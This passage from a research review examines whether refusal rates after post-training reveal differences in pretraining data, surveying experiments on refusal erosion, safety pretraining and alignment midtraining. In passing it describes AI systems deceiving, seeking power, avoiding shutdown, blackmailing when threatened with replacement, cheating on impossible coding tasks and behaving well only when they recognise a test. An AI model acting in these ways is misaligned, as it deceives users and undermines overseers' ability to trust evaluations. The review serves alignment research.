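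In Maini and colleagues' experiments, rewriting harmful text and filtering lowered the rate of harmful responses after the math training by 5.2 points, from 38.8% to 33.6%. Adding refusal dialogues and moral education articles lowered it by another 13.6 points. Since the articles were adapted from the dialogues, almost three quarters of the improvement came from refusal dialogues or material derived from them. The split might have been different if the researchers had added the steps in another order.

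Extra practice can't easily explain everything in the timing study. The model that started at 0% saw the most refusal dialogues, but with standard sampling it wasn't the safest assistant. Extra practice could more easily explain the results of the comparison with the safe-only model, which saw no refusal dialogues.

Whether an improvement comes from early practice at refusing doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a safer product, but it matters to a researcher who wants to use refusal rates to judge other changes, such as removing dangerous knowledge or adding stories about well-behaved AI systems, as Tice and colleagues did. These changes don't teach refusal directly, so they may affect the refusal rate much less. Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem, since 4chan posts are unlikely to teach a model to decline requests. They still found a large difference after DPO,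 though in toxicity rather than refusal.

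## Can two assistants refuse equally often and still differ?

Two assistants can refuse at nearly the same rate, yet the same further training can lower that rate much more in one than in the other. Lu and colleagues found this in models that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. The models refused almost equally often after SFT, but after DPO their refusal rates on the same prompts clearly differed.

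### Six versions of one model

The last 500 million tokens added about 1% to what each of the six models had already trained on. For the web-text model, the baseline, these tokens came from educational web pages. The safety-text model trained on harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The researchers had only 219 million tokens of such text, so the model trained on it about 2.3 times.

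The DPO pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by an AI system. The pairs rewarded helpfulness rather than safety, so any loss of refusal during DPO was a side effect.

The researchers measured that loss as refusal erosion. For a model $c$, it is

$$E(c) = R_{\text{SFT}}(c) - R_{\text{DPO}}(c)$$

Protection is how much less refusal a model lost than the web-text model did:

$$P(c) = E(\text{web}) - E(c)$$

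A model can finish with a high refusal rate because it started high or because it lost little, and erosion separates the two.

After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model refused 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks. DPO then reduced these rates to 57.3% and 64.2%. The safety-text model started 1.3 points behind and finished 6.9 points ahead, so its refusal rate fell by 8.2 points less. The table shows the losses in percentage points.

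| Benchmark | Lost by web-text model | Lost by safety-text model | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, harmful part | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

About two-thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, whose harmful part has only 200 prompts, but the difference has the same direction on all three benchmarks. The difference also isn't due to the safety-text model having seen the test questions, because the researchers excluded prompts that overlapped with the sources of the safety text from these figures. They removed 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts and a handful from the other two benchmarks.

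### Did a ceiling hide the difference after SFT?

After SFT, the web-text model refused about 89.5% of the requests and the safety-text model about 88.2%, so both could still have refused more. The safety-text model's lead after DPO was about 0.29 in log-odds. The same lead after SFT would have put its refusal rate at about 91.9%, or 2.4 points above the web-text model's. A ceiling effect could have shrunk that lead, but it could not have put the safety-text model behind. The two models refused about equally often because the same SFT examples had taught them to refuse.

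Lu and colleagues also found the later difference without a special test, using the same plain requests and the same list of refusal phrases at both stages. In their experiment, the stage at which they measured refusal mattered more than the kind of test. Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment with 4chan text, where the toxicity gap was much larger after DPO than after SFT.

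Most finished assistants have been through preference training or reinforcement learning, so testing after DPO is closer to testing a real product. But few developers would release an assistant that refuses only about 60% of harmful requests. They would probably add safety examples to the later training, which could make the two models behave similarly again.

### How good was the match after SFT?

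Lu and colleagues treat the models as matched after SFT because none of the other five differed significantly from the safety-text model. With only three seeds per model, that is weak evidence of equality. The web-text model's observed lead of 1.3 points (p = 0.069) suggests a true lead of anywhere from about zero to three points. Such a lead can't explain why the safety-text model later finished ahead.

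The six models were probably not all equal after SFT. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ, gave an F statistic of 3.3, or a p-value of about 0.04 with six models and three seeds each. After DPO, F rose to 16.4. A large enough refusal test might therefore have detected some differences after SFT, but anyone who used those differences to choose between the safety-text and web-text models would have picked the one that later lost more.

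The three seeds cover SFT, DPO and evaluation, but apparently not the final 500 million tokens of pretraining, so an unusual run at that stage could have affected the result. Results from a second safety-text model make this less likely. That model was trained on the 219 million tokens only once and lost 35.3 points on XSTest, compared with 35.7 for the full version and 51.2 for the web-text model in the same set of runs.

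### Which text protected refusal, and when

Models that finished training on mathematics or a different collection of web pages gained no protection, so more training alone wasn't enough. Prose about norms and AI conduct gave no consistent benefit either, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. The safety-text model therefore doesn't seem to have kept its refusals simply because it saw more refusal phrases. Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals tied to reasons why something is harmful may be harder to erode, but they haven't tested this directly.

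The results for synthetic educational text fit that explanation less well. This text isn't about safety, but it protected refusal strongly on XSTest and somewhat on BeaverTails, though only weakly on AdvBench. After DPO, the model trained on it didn't differ significantly from the safety-text model (p = 0.59). Safety content may be one of several kinds of text that help.

The researchers also ran SFT and DPO on the original model without any extra pretraining. It refused 87.6% of the requests after SFT, but its refusal rate then fell 37.8 points, more than that of either the web-text or the safety-text model. Some of the protection therefore came from the extra pretraining itself, and comparing the safety-text model with the web-text model controls for that.

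The order of the text also mattered. Two further models each trained on 500 million tokens of web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders. The model trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points during DPO, and the model trained on it first lost 35.9. In the second model, the web text that followed apparently undid most of the benefit.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Sam and colleagues that introducing safety data before the end of pretraining helps. But in their experiment, every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end.

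### Other training methods and another model

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic produced a similar difference. After SFT, Lu and colleagues trained the web-text and safety-text models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models reached similar accuracy, 59.4% and 58.7%, but the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text model's by 6.1. On a second task, in which the models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, the refusal rates fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

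The safety-text model learned the arithmetic as well as the other model did, and in a check with one seed, DPO changed the weights of both by almost exactly the same amount. General resistance to training therefore doesn't explain why the safety-text model kept its refusals. The two models weren't clearly separated along an internal refusal direction either, so the mechanism remains unknown.

DPO on about 20,000 human votes between chatbot answers removed much less refusal, 9.1 points from the web-text model and 6.8 from the safety-text model. These losses differed by only 2.3 points, but the safety-text model again lost about three-quarters as much as the web-text model. If that ratio held for a recipe that removed only 3 points from the web-text model, the losses would differ by less than 1 point. How well a refusal test detects the pretraining difference therefore depends partly on how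 much refusal the later training removes.

The researchers repeated the main comparison with Pythia-1B, an older open model with different pretraining data. After SFT, its web-text version refused 84.3% of harmful requests and its safety-text version 79.6%. After DPO, the rates were 59.0% and 69.1%. Because the two versions had different refusal rates after SFT, this is weaker evidence that DPO can erode refusals differently in models that start out equal. But it shows even more clearly that a refusal test after SFT can rank two models in the wrong order.

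### When the safety text is a smaller share of training

The protection faded when the safety text made up a smaller share of training. The same 500 million tokens gave an uncertain result when added after 504 billion tokens of training, and almost no protection after 4 trillion. In models that had trained on 49 billion tokens, adding 50 million tokens of safety text, or about 0.1% of the earlier training, still gave clear protection, but adding 5 million, or about 0.01%, gave almost none.

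At 4 trillion tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench were too close to 100% to show whether the effect had disappeared. After DPO, the web-text model refused 99.7% of the prompts and the safety-text model refused 99.9%.

The other two benchmarks left more room for a difference to appear. On BeaverTails, the web-text model refused 70.9% of the time and the safety-text model 69.9%. On the harmful part of XSTest, the rates were 84.7% and 80.7%. The standard deviations across seeds were between 1.6 and 3.2 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. But the safety-text model refused slightly less often on both benchmarks, so there is no sign that it had an advantage. The effect on refusal had probably faded, at least for a dose of safety text this small.

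A developer could use a larger dose, but 1% of Olmo 3's largest pretraining run, which used 5.9 trillion tokens, would be 59 billion tokens. That is more than half the size of the Olmo 3 family's midtraining. It is unknown whether a 1% share would have the same effect at that scale.

### Did more refusal mean less harm?

The safety-text model also kept more of its unnecessary refusals. OR-Bench has one set of safe or borderline prompts that models often refuse and another of toxic prompts. The safety-text model's protection was 13.5 points on the safe or borderline set and 11.3 on the toxic set, so it had not become better at telling the two apart. The Pythia models did better, since the safety-text version refused more harmful requests while over-refusal after DPO was almost identical in the two versions (37.8% and 37.7%).

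When Lu and colleagues used WildGuard to judge how harmful the answers were, they found at most a weak difference between the web-text and safety-text models. The web-text model complied more often, but some of its extra answers may have been too poor to be harmful, which is plausible for a model with 1 billion parameters. The change in pretraining data therefore showed up in the refusal rate, but it might not have shown up in the rate of harmful responses. The safety-text model also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four tests of general ability.

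These results support a narrow claim about how firmly a model holds on to refusal. Tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and personality showed no consistent differences between the models.

### Does further training bring back the base model?

If benign fine-tuning moved an assistant back toward its base model, measuring refusal after fine-tuning would be a natural way to reveal differences in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models do tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They treat training as data compression and compare a model to two springs joined end to end, with the large pretraining dataset as the stiff spring and the small alignment dataset as the soft one. When new training pulls on both, the soft spring stretches further.

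In their notation, the pull $F$ is related to each dataset $D_i$ by

$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{model}} \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of the dataset and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is how much further the model's outputs have moved from it. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the same pull moves the model 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

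To test this, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples scored better at first, but their scores then fell faster before leveling off. Scores also fell faster initially in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. But the unsafe examples directly taught the opposite behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that harmless data would have the same effect. The researchers also varied only the amount of pretraining, not its content.

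Evidence is mixed on whether benign fine-tuning moves models back toward their pretrained behavior. Maini and colleagues' two models hardly differed after SFT but moved far apart again after math training, which looks like a return toward their base models. Sam and colleagues also saw their clearest gaps at that stage. But when Tice and colleagues trained their models further on benign data, misalignment did not return to its pretraining level.

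Lu and colleagues' order experiment is also hard to explain by dataset size alone. Both models trained on the same amounts of the same web and safety text, but the one that saw the safety text last lost much less of its refusal behavior. An explanation based on pretraining would need to include when the model saw the text as well as how much it saw.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account in which equal behavior doesn't imply an equal response to training. Let $q$ be the probability that a model's reply will be aligned, for example that it will refuse a harmful request. At one position in the reply, a small training step changes this probability by approximately

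$$\Delta q \approx q(1-q)\,(p^{+} - p^{-}) \cdot \Delta z$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the model's distribution over next tokens when the reply turns out aligned, $p^{-}$ is the distribution when it doesn't, and $\Delta z$ is the change in the scores the model gives to each token. A refusal rate estimates only $q$. Two models can have the same $q$ but different $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, so the same training can change their refusal rates by different amounts. Change is also slow when $q$ is near 100%, because the factor $q(1-q)$ is about 25 times as large at 50% as at 99%.

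Huang and colleagues tested a related prediction, that models are easier to align if they have been aligned before. After later fine-tuning had weakened a model's safety behavior, a second round of safety training worked faster than the first. Their experiments studied earlier fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so they make this explanation of Lu and colleagues' result plausible but don't confirm it.

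Models with similar refusal rates can also differ once someone deliberately weakens their refusal. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) found this by comparing models with different pretraining data.

### Other abilities fade at different rates too

The same pattern occurs with abilities unrelated to safety. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three stages. In one series, they trained a model with 135 million parameters on web text, then on text about music, and finally on text about chemistry. They varied how much of the music text they also mixed into the first stage, from none to all of it.

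The experiment measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the second stage, every model trained on music until it stopped improving, so all of them finished that stage with nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. Testing the models right after the music stage would have suggested that the early exposure made no difference.

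In a second series, each model was trained on the music text exactly once, part of it during pretraining and the rest afterwards. Moving more of the text into pretraining raised the loss on music after the second stage but lowered it after the third. As in the Pythia experiment, choosing models by the earlier test would have selected the ones that later did worse.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a simple two-layer linear network. Pretraining that includes some music lets the network develop features used only for music. Without that exposure, those features have zero strength, and in this network a feature that starts post-training at zero stays at zero. The network then has to learn music by altering features it also uses for other text. The chemistry training overwrites those changes, but it leaves music-only features intact because chemistry text doesn't activate them. Real language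 models are far more complicated, so this is only a possible mechanism.

The benefit also appeared in most of the experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, including one that used a modern instruction dataset with some safety examples. But with FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure didn't noticeably improve the balance between remembering the instructions and learning the new material. None of these experiments measured refusal.

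The researchers also tested whether a base model's loss could predict forgetting in OLMo-2-7B. They trained the SFT version on chemistry text and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 answers from its SFT data. It forgot least about the answers that the base model had already found easy to predict. Among answers that the SFT model predicted equally well, it forgot those familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the others. The base model's loss therefore predicted differences in forgetting that the SFT model's current performance did not, although the test compared answers within one model rather than models with different pretraining.

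## If refusal shows nothing, is the test blind or has the effect gone?

When two assistants refuse equally often, a test whose results can vary more can help show whether their pretraining still makes a difference. Two teams ran such tests on models trained on synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. In the first experiment, small models still made very different choices after identical post-training. In the second, after a larger model went through reasoning training, the documents made a clear difference only on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject. A null result on refusal could therefore mean that the refusal test missed a real difference in the first experiment and that the effect had faded in the second.

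### Small models trained on stories of good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first version was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, they removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic papers, news articles, lectures and film summaries in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The AI always takes the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other's.

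The test questions describe similar decisions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the system's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question but none for the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether the lesson carries over to new scenarios.

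All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows what percentage of the time each chose the misaligned action. The assistants had a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Article questions, base model | Article questions, assistant | Textbook questions, base model | Textbook questions, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
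| Filtered | 30.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered plus misaligned examples | 50.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Unfiltered plus aligned examples | 9.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

On the article questions, post-training narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned examples from 35.5 points to 24.2. The gap after post-training was also 24.2 points on the textbook questions, so the effect wasn't limited to scenarios from the documents. The benefit of filtering shrank proportionally more, from 13.8 points to 5.8 on the article questions. Each version was trained only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a 24-point gap on both sets.

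### Why did misaligned examples lead to a better assistant?

Before post-training, the model trained on misaligned examples chose the misaligned action more often than the unfiltered model. After post-training, it chose that action much less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes the behavior easier to target in post-training, which is also how Li, Chen and colleagues explained their 4chan results.

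Two other versions complicate this. One was trained on the misaligned examples only during midtraining, and the other only in an extra billion tokens at the end. After post-training, both were still more misaligned than the unfiltered model, though their misalignment rates had fallen a lot. The next table gives the assistants' results on the article questions with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to what the base models were given.

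| When the model saw misaligned examples | Base model (%) | Assistant (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (unfiltered) | 44.7 | 41.0 | 3.7 |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 50.8 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| During midtraining only | 67.2 | 46.8 | 20.4 |
| In the final billion tokens only | 73.5 | 47.5 | 26.0 |

All three versions with misaligned examples improved by more than 20 points, while the unfiltered model improved by less than 4. This fits the suggestion that exposure makes bad behavior easier to remove. The version that saw the examples throughout finished lowest mainly because it started lowest of the three.

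That low starting point is puzzling, because this version had trained on about ten times as much misaligned text as the other two. Its misalignment rate dropped sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no explanation for the drop, and it could be an accident of a single training run.

Of the four main versions, the one that scored best as a base model also became the best finished assistant. But the unfiltered base model scored better than the one with misaligned examples, and this order was reversed in the finished assistants.

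### Misuse by users and misconduct by AI systems

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline misuse, meaning requests from users for something harmful. Tice and colleagues' questions are about misconduct by the AI system itself, such as deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding being shut down. The safety examples in their post-training came largely from three public datasets about misuse, with topics such as dangerous information and toxic language, so the model received little direct instruction on the decisions in the questions.

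The researchers use this mismatch to explain why post-training made some of their best models slightly worse. Without a system prompt, the misalignment rate of the model trained with aligned examples rose from 9.2% to 13.2%. For a version trained on the aligned examples only in the final billion tokens, it rose from 0.9% to 15.2%. Post-training on other subjects can apparently undo part of what a model has just learned.

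The mismatch could also explain why so much of the difference survived. Identical training on misuse may make models respond alike to harmful requests but leave them different in situations the training didn't cover. If so, refusal is a particularly poor test of pretraining's effects, because post-training targets it most directly.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Tice and colleagues report no refusal rates for ordinary harmful requests, so their four assistants might have differed there too. Their identical safety training makes similar refusal rates likely but not certain. The researchers also didn't try post-training on examples of misconduct, which might have removed the difference between the assistants on the researchers' own questions.

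Tice and colleagues' questions can also have a ceiling, leaving plenty of room for differences among their small models but almost none among the best commercial assistants. With the same request to be helpful, honest and harmless, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. It could tell the options apart, since it chose that action 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Even OLMo 2 7B, which had none of the synthetic documents, chose it only 7.7% of the time, slightly less often than the model with aligned examples.

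### Other tests of the same models

Tice and colleagues also gave their models a personality questionnaire. The base model with aligned examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered base model. Most of these differences disappeared after post-training. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that the effect of pretraining was gone, but the same assistants still differed by 24 points on the questions about misconduct.

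Benign fine-tuning revealed a large difference between Maini and colleagues' models, but not between Tice and colleagues' models. Tice and colleagues trained theirs on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and misalignment rates generally stayed where they had been at the end of post-training. This may be because Maini and colleagues' post-training had directly suppressed harmful answers, and benign fine-tuning on math weakened that suppression. Tice and colleagues' post-training had done less to suppress misconduct, so further training had less to uncover.

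In a harsher test, they trained the four assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four assistants showed this effect with each of the three datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The aligned examples had changed the model's default behavior but didn't protect it from training that pushed in the opposite direction. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' safety text gave no advantage in refusal after SFT but made refusal more durable during DPO.

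### The same documents in a larger reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model similar to o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents. Between pretraining and post-training, one version trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI systems (roughly 340 million tokens). A second trained on the same number of documents about misaligned systems, and a third skipped this stage.

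All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar general abilities.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked as expected. The version with aligned documents scored best, and the version with misaligned documents scored worst. The gaps were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' own models, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. A ceiling effect could again explain part of the reduction, since all three versions chose the aligned action much more often than those models had.

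The order did not hold in seven chat tests, which included deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior, and willingness to blackmail a person when threatened with replacement. On five of the seven, the versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. Of the other two, the aligned documents gave a better result on blackmail and the misaligned documents on a benchmark about concern for human well-being.

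The researchers also tested the models as agents, checking whether they secretly broke rules or cheated on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The version with aligned documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another. The three versions' average scores across all the tests didn't differ significantly.

A refusal ceiling can't explain these results, because no safety training had raised refusal rates and the tests measured other behavior. The chat tests could also detect some changes in the model, since scores on six of the seven improved during reinforcement learning.

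The documents did have some effect in chat. Both midtrained versions did at least as well as the version without midtraining on every chat test, and considerably better on blackmail and concern for well-being. But it made no consistent difference whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well or badly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may draw the model's attention to questions of alignment, which could help it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. Comparing only the two midtrained versions would not have shown the improvement they shared.

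### Why did the difference fade?

#### Distance from the training text

OpenAI's results suggest that the effect weakens as the test gets further from the training text. The difference was clearest on the questions behind the documents, smaller on the textbook questions, and inconsistent in chat and agent tests. Tice and colleagues found something similar when they rewrote classic novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion and used about 880 million tokens of these stories in midtraining. The stories improved scores on the misconduct questions much less than the targeted documents did, even though there were only about 500 million tokens of the latter. Much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, which could also explain the smaller improvement.

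The format of the test may also matter. Tice and colleagues' questions offer two written options, whereas a chat or agent test requires the model to produce its own action. A model could learn which option an aligned AI is supposed to pick without becoming much more likely to act that way when no options are listed.

#### When the model saw the text

Minder and colleagues found that the timing of an intervention can determine which tests detect it. They inserted first-person reflections on values either throughout pretraining or only near its end, and gave every version the same SFT. They tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to decide whether to report them.

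Reflections throughout pretraining led to better choices in these dilemmas, but late reflections didn't. On average across eight tests with harmful requests, most involving attacks, late reflections worked at least as well as those throughout pretraining. A developer who looked only at the harmful requests would have concluded that late insertion was enough.

OpenAI also added its documents late and found little effect on tests far from their subject. Late additions worked well for Tice and colleagues, but they measured the result on questions close to the documents. The three experiments suggest that late text can change behavior near its own subject without having much effect elsewhere. OpenAI's experiment had no version with early documents, so it can't confirm this.

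#### The amount of text

OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Tice and colleagues saw a large effect from a comparable amount. In their 6.9-billion-parameter model, 500 million tokens of aligned examples in the final stage lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 44.7% to 0.9%. Most of the change during midtraining also came early, when the models had seen only a fraction of the synthetic text.

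However, a commercial model has probably trained on far more text beforehand, and Lu and colleagues found that a fixed dose lost its effect on refusal as the amount of earlier training increased. OpenAI's dose was large enough to affect the multiple-choice results, but changing behavior less closely related to the documents might have required a larger one.

#### Model size

Model size alone is unlikely to explain a null result on refusal. Young reports on the forum LessWrong that midtraining on synthetic documents could control where misalignment appeared in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The documents described AI systems that could be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, but were aligned otherwise.

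In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of early over late reflections on the moral dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and data. Neither result suggests that pretraining's influence disappears simply because a model is bigger.

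#### Awareness of being tested

Documents about AI systems in suspicious situations could teach a model to recognize such situations as tests. The model might then behave well during the test without its dispositions having improved. OpenAI raised this possibility but didn't measure it.

Awareness of being tested could explain why both kinds of document improved some chat scores. It explains the overall pattern less naturally, because the two versions still differed on the multiple-choice questions, which are probably the easiest to recognize as a test. Awareness could also affect the two versions differently. A model trained on documents about aligned systems might behave well in a test because it predicts that an AI would, while one trained on documents about misaligned systems might do so to avoid being caught.

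### What later training does with earlier text

Reasoning training could also have weakened the effect, since Tice and colleagues used only SFT and DPO. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied how different kinds of later training change the effect of midtraining. In its invented task, a model assigns one of five ships to a trade route. One version of the model was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit.

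Both versions then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the researchers made the motives conflict, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. These figures are for GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., 2026) describes this kind of effect. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Baines and colleagues credit that paper with first showing that midtraining can change how a model generalizes from later fine-tuning, including to behavior the fine-tuning never demonstrated.

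This kind of effect is easy to miss. The two versions of the ship model would make the same choices on tasks like their fine-tuning examples, because either motive gives the right answer. They would differ only where the motives conflict. Refusal training may similarly teach two base models to decline the same blunt requests for different reasons. A test that uses only blunt requests would then show no difference, although the models might respond differently to an unfamiliar situation.

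#### A few examples can override the effect

A small change in the fine-tuning examples greatly weakened the effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favored profit, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time instead of 90%. The opposite change reduced the second model's preference for profit from 92% to 46%. Across models from 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, changing the fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

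Ordinary questions in chat didn't reveal this reversal. With or without the 2% of profit examples, the charter-trained models gave about equally accurate answers about the rules and were about equally likely to express a preference for rules over profit. Here the chat test missed a large difference in behavior, but that difference came from fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that chat tests miss differences in pretraining.

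The midtrained motive also carried over only partly to rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning covered five of the seven rules, with every example following the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that was not trained on documents about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed models following the two rules. This supports the distance explanation, since midtraining worked better when it included examples of the behavior being tested.

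#### Reinforcement learning weakened it further

The researchers then compared SFT with reinforcement learning in a version of Gemma 4. With SFT on the ambiguous examples, charter midtraining raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points. With reinforcement learning on the same task and no written reasoning, midtraining raised the rate by only 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit. When the model reasoned before answering, midtraining gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning, which then reduced that advantage slightly.

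This makes reinforcement learning a plausible reason for the null results at OpenAI, though the two experiments rewarded different things. Baines and colleagues rewarded choices in the task they later tested, while OpenAI rewarded success in mathematics, programming and other reasoning. Reinforcement learning also isn't necessary for such a null result, since Minder and colleagues' late reflections failed to improve choices in moral dilemmas after SFT alone.

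The effect also depends on the match between pretraining and post-training. In Minder and colleagues' main experiments, the same generator and constitution produced both the SFT answers and the reflections, so the answers connected the assistant to the values in its pretraining data. When the researchers kept the prompts but used ordinary answers, the benefits of the reflections shrank. OpenAI's post-training likewise did nothing to connect the assistant with the well-behaved AI systems in its documents.

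The Gemma model's written reasoning shows that a model can remember the midtraining text without that text determining what it does. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

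## When is default behavior worth measuring, and how can the test be made sensitive?

Default behavior is worth measuring when researchers want to know how an assistant treats its ordinary users, or whether a pretraining change has done any harm. To use it as evidence about what pretraining did, they also need a test on which the models don't score near the maximum, and they have to show that the test could have detected a difference. Ordinary chat requests are enough for this if researchers choose the prompts carefully and repeat the training runs.

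### What an ordinary refusal test can support

Most users never attack an assistant or train it further. A developer who wants to know how often these users will get a harmful answer can measure that rate directly, but the result covers only the setting tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on their own and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work on a task. On benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, two of the scaffolds each lowered the average score by 0.8 points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

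A pretraining change that never alters default behavior may have little value in ordinary use, but a null result on one benchmark doesn't show that a change has no effect on default behavior. If users send a million harmful requests, raising the refusal rate from 99% to 99.39% would reduce the number not refused from 10,000 to about 6,100, though a benchmark of 500 prompts would probably miss the improvement. A pretraining change could also let a developer reach the same refusal rate with less safety data, or protect an open model that other people train further.

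Tests of default behavior take few resources to run, and the same prompts work on almost any assistant. But their scores are comparable only if the rest of the test stays the same. When Gringras changed questions from multiple choice to open-ended, many scores moved by about 5 to 20 points. Detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a judge model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Comparing models within one study is therefore much safer than comparing them across papers.

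Default behavior is perhaps most useful for checking whether an intervention has done harm. Someone who removes dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data may not expect refusals to change, but still needs to know that the assistant hasn't started answering more harmful requests or refusing more harmless ones. The researcher hopes to find no difference here, and an insensitive test is the most likely to show none, even if the behavior has changed.

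### Varying the amount of safety training

A sensitive experiment would give every base model the same post-training recipe and repeat it with several amounts of safety data, starting from none. Suppose the log-odds of refusal rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of safety examples $n$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

Here $p$ is the refusal rate, $\alpha$ reflects how inclined the model already is to refuse, and $\beta$ is how quickly it learns from the examples. The next table uses invented numbers in which $\beta$ is 1, the model without the intervention needs 500 examples to refuse 90% of requests, and the intervention adds 0.5 to $\alpha$.

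| Safety examples | Refusal without the intervention (%) | Refusal with it (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 12.4 |
| 500 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 0.4 |

A researcher would need thousands of prompts to detect the gap between the models with 5,000 examples, but only a few hundred at 50 examples. The results also show how much less safety data the changed model needs, which is a more useful measure than the gap itself. To reach a given refusal rate, it needs $e^{-0.5/\beta}$ times as many examples as the unchanged model, or about 61%. It would reach 90% refusal with about 300 examples instead of 500.

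The equation doesn't cover the case with no safety examples, but that case is worth including because it shows how much refusal comes from the base model and the rest of the recipe. OpenAI left out safety training for a similar reason when it tested documents about well-behaved AI systems.

However, few developers would release an assistant trained on 50 safety examples or none. A gap that appears only in such assistants suggests that the intervention could replace some safety training, not that users of a finished product would notice a difference. The experiment therefore also needs at least one version trained with a full post-training recipe, including preference training or reinforcement learning. That version won't always be the least sensitive, since Lu and colleagues' models differed more clearly after DPO than after SFT.

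### Repeating pretraining as well as post-training

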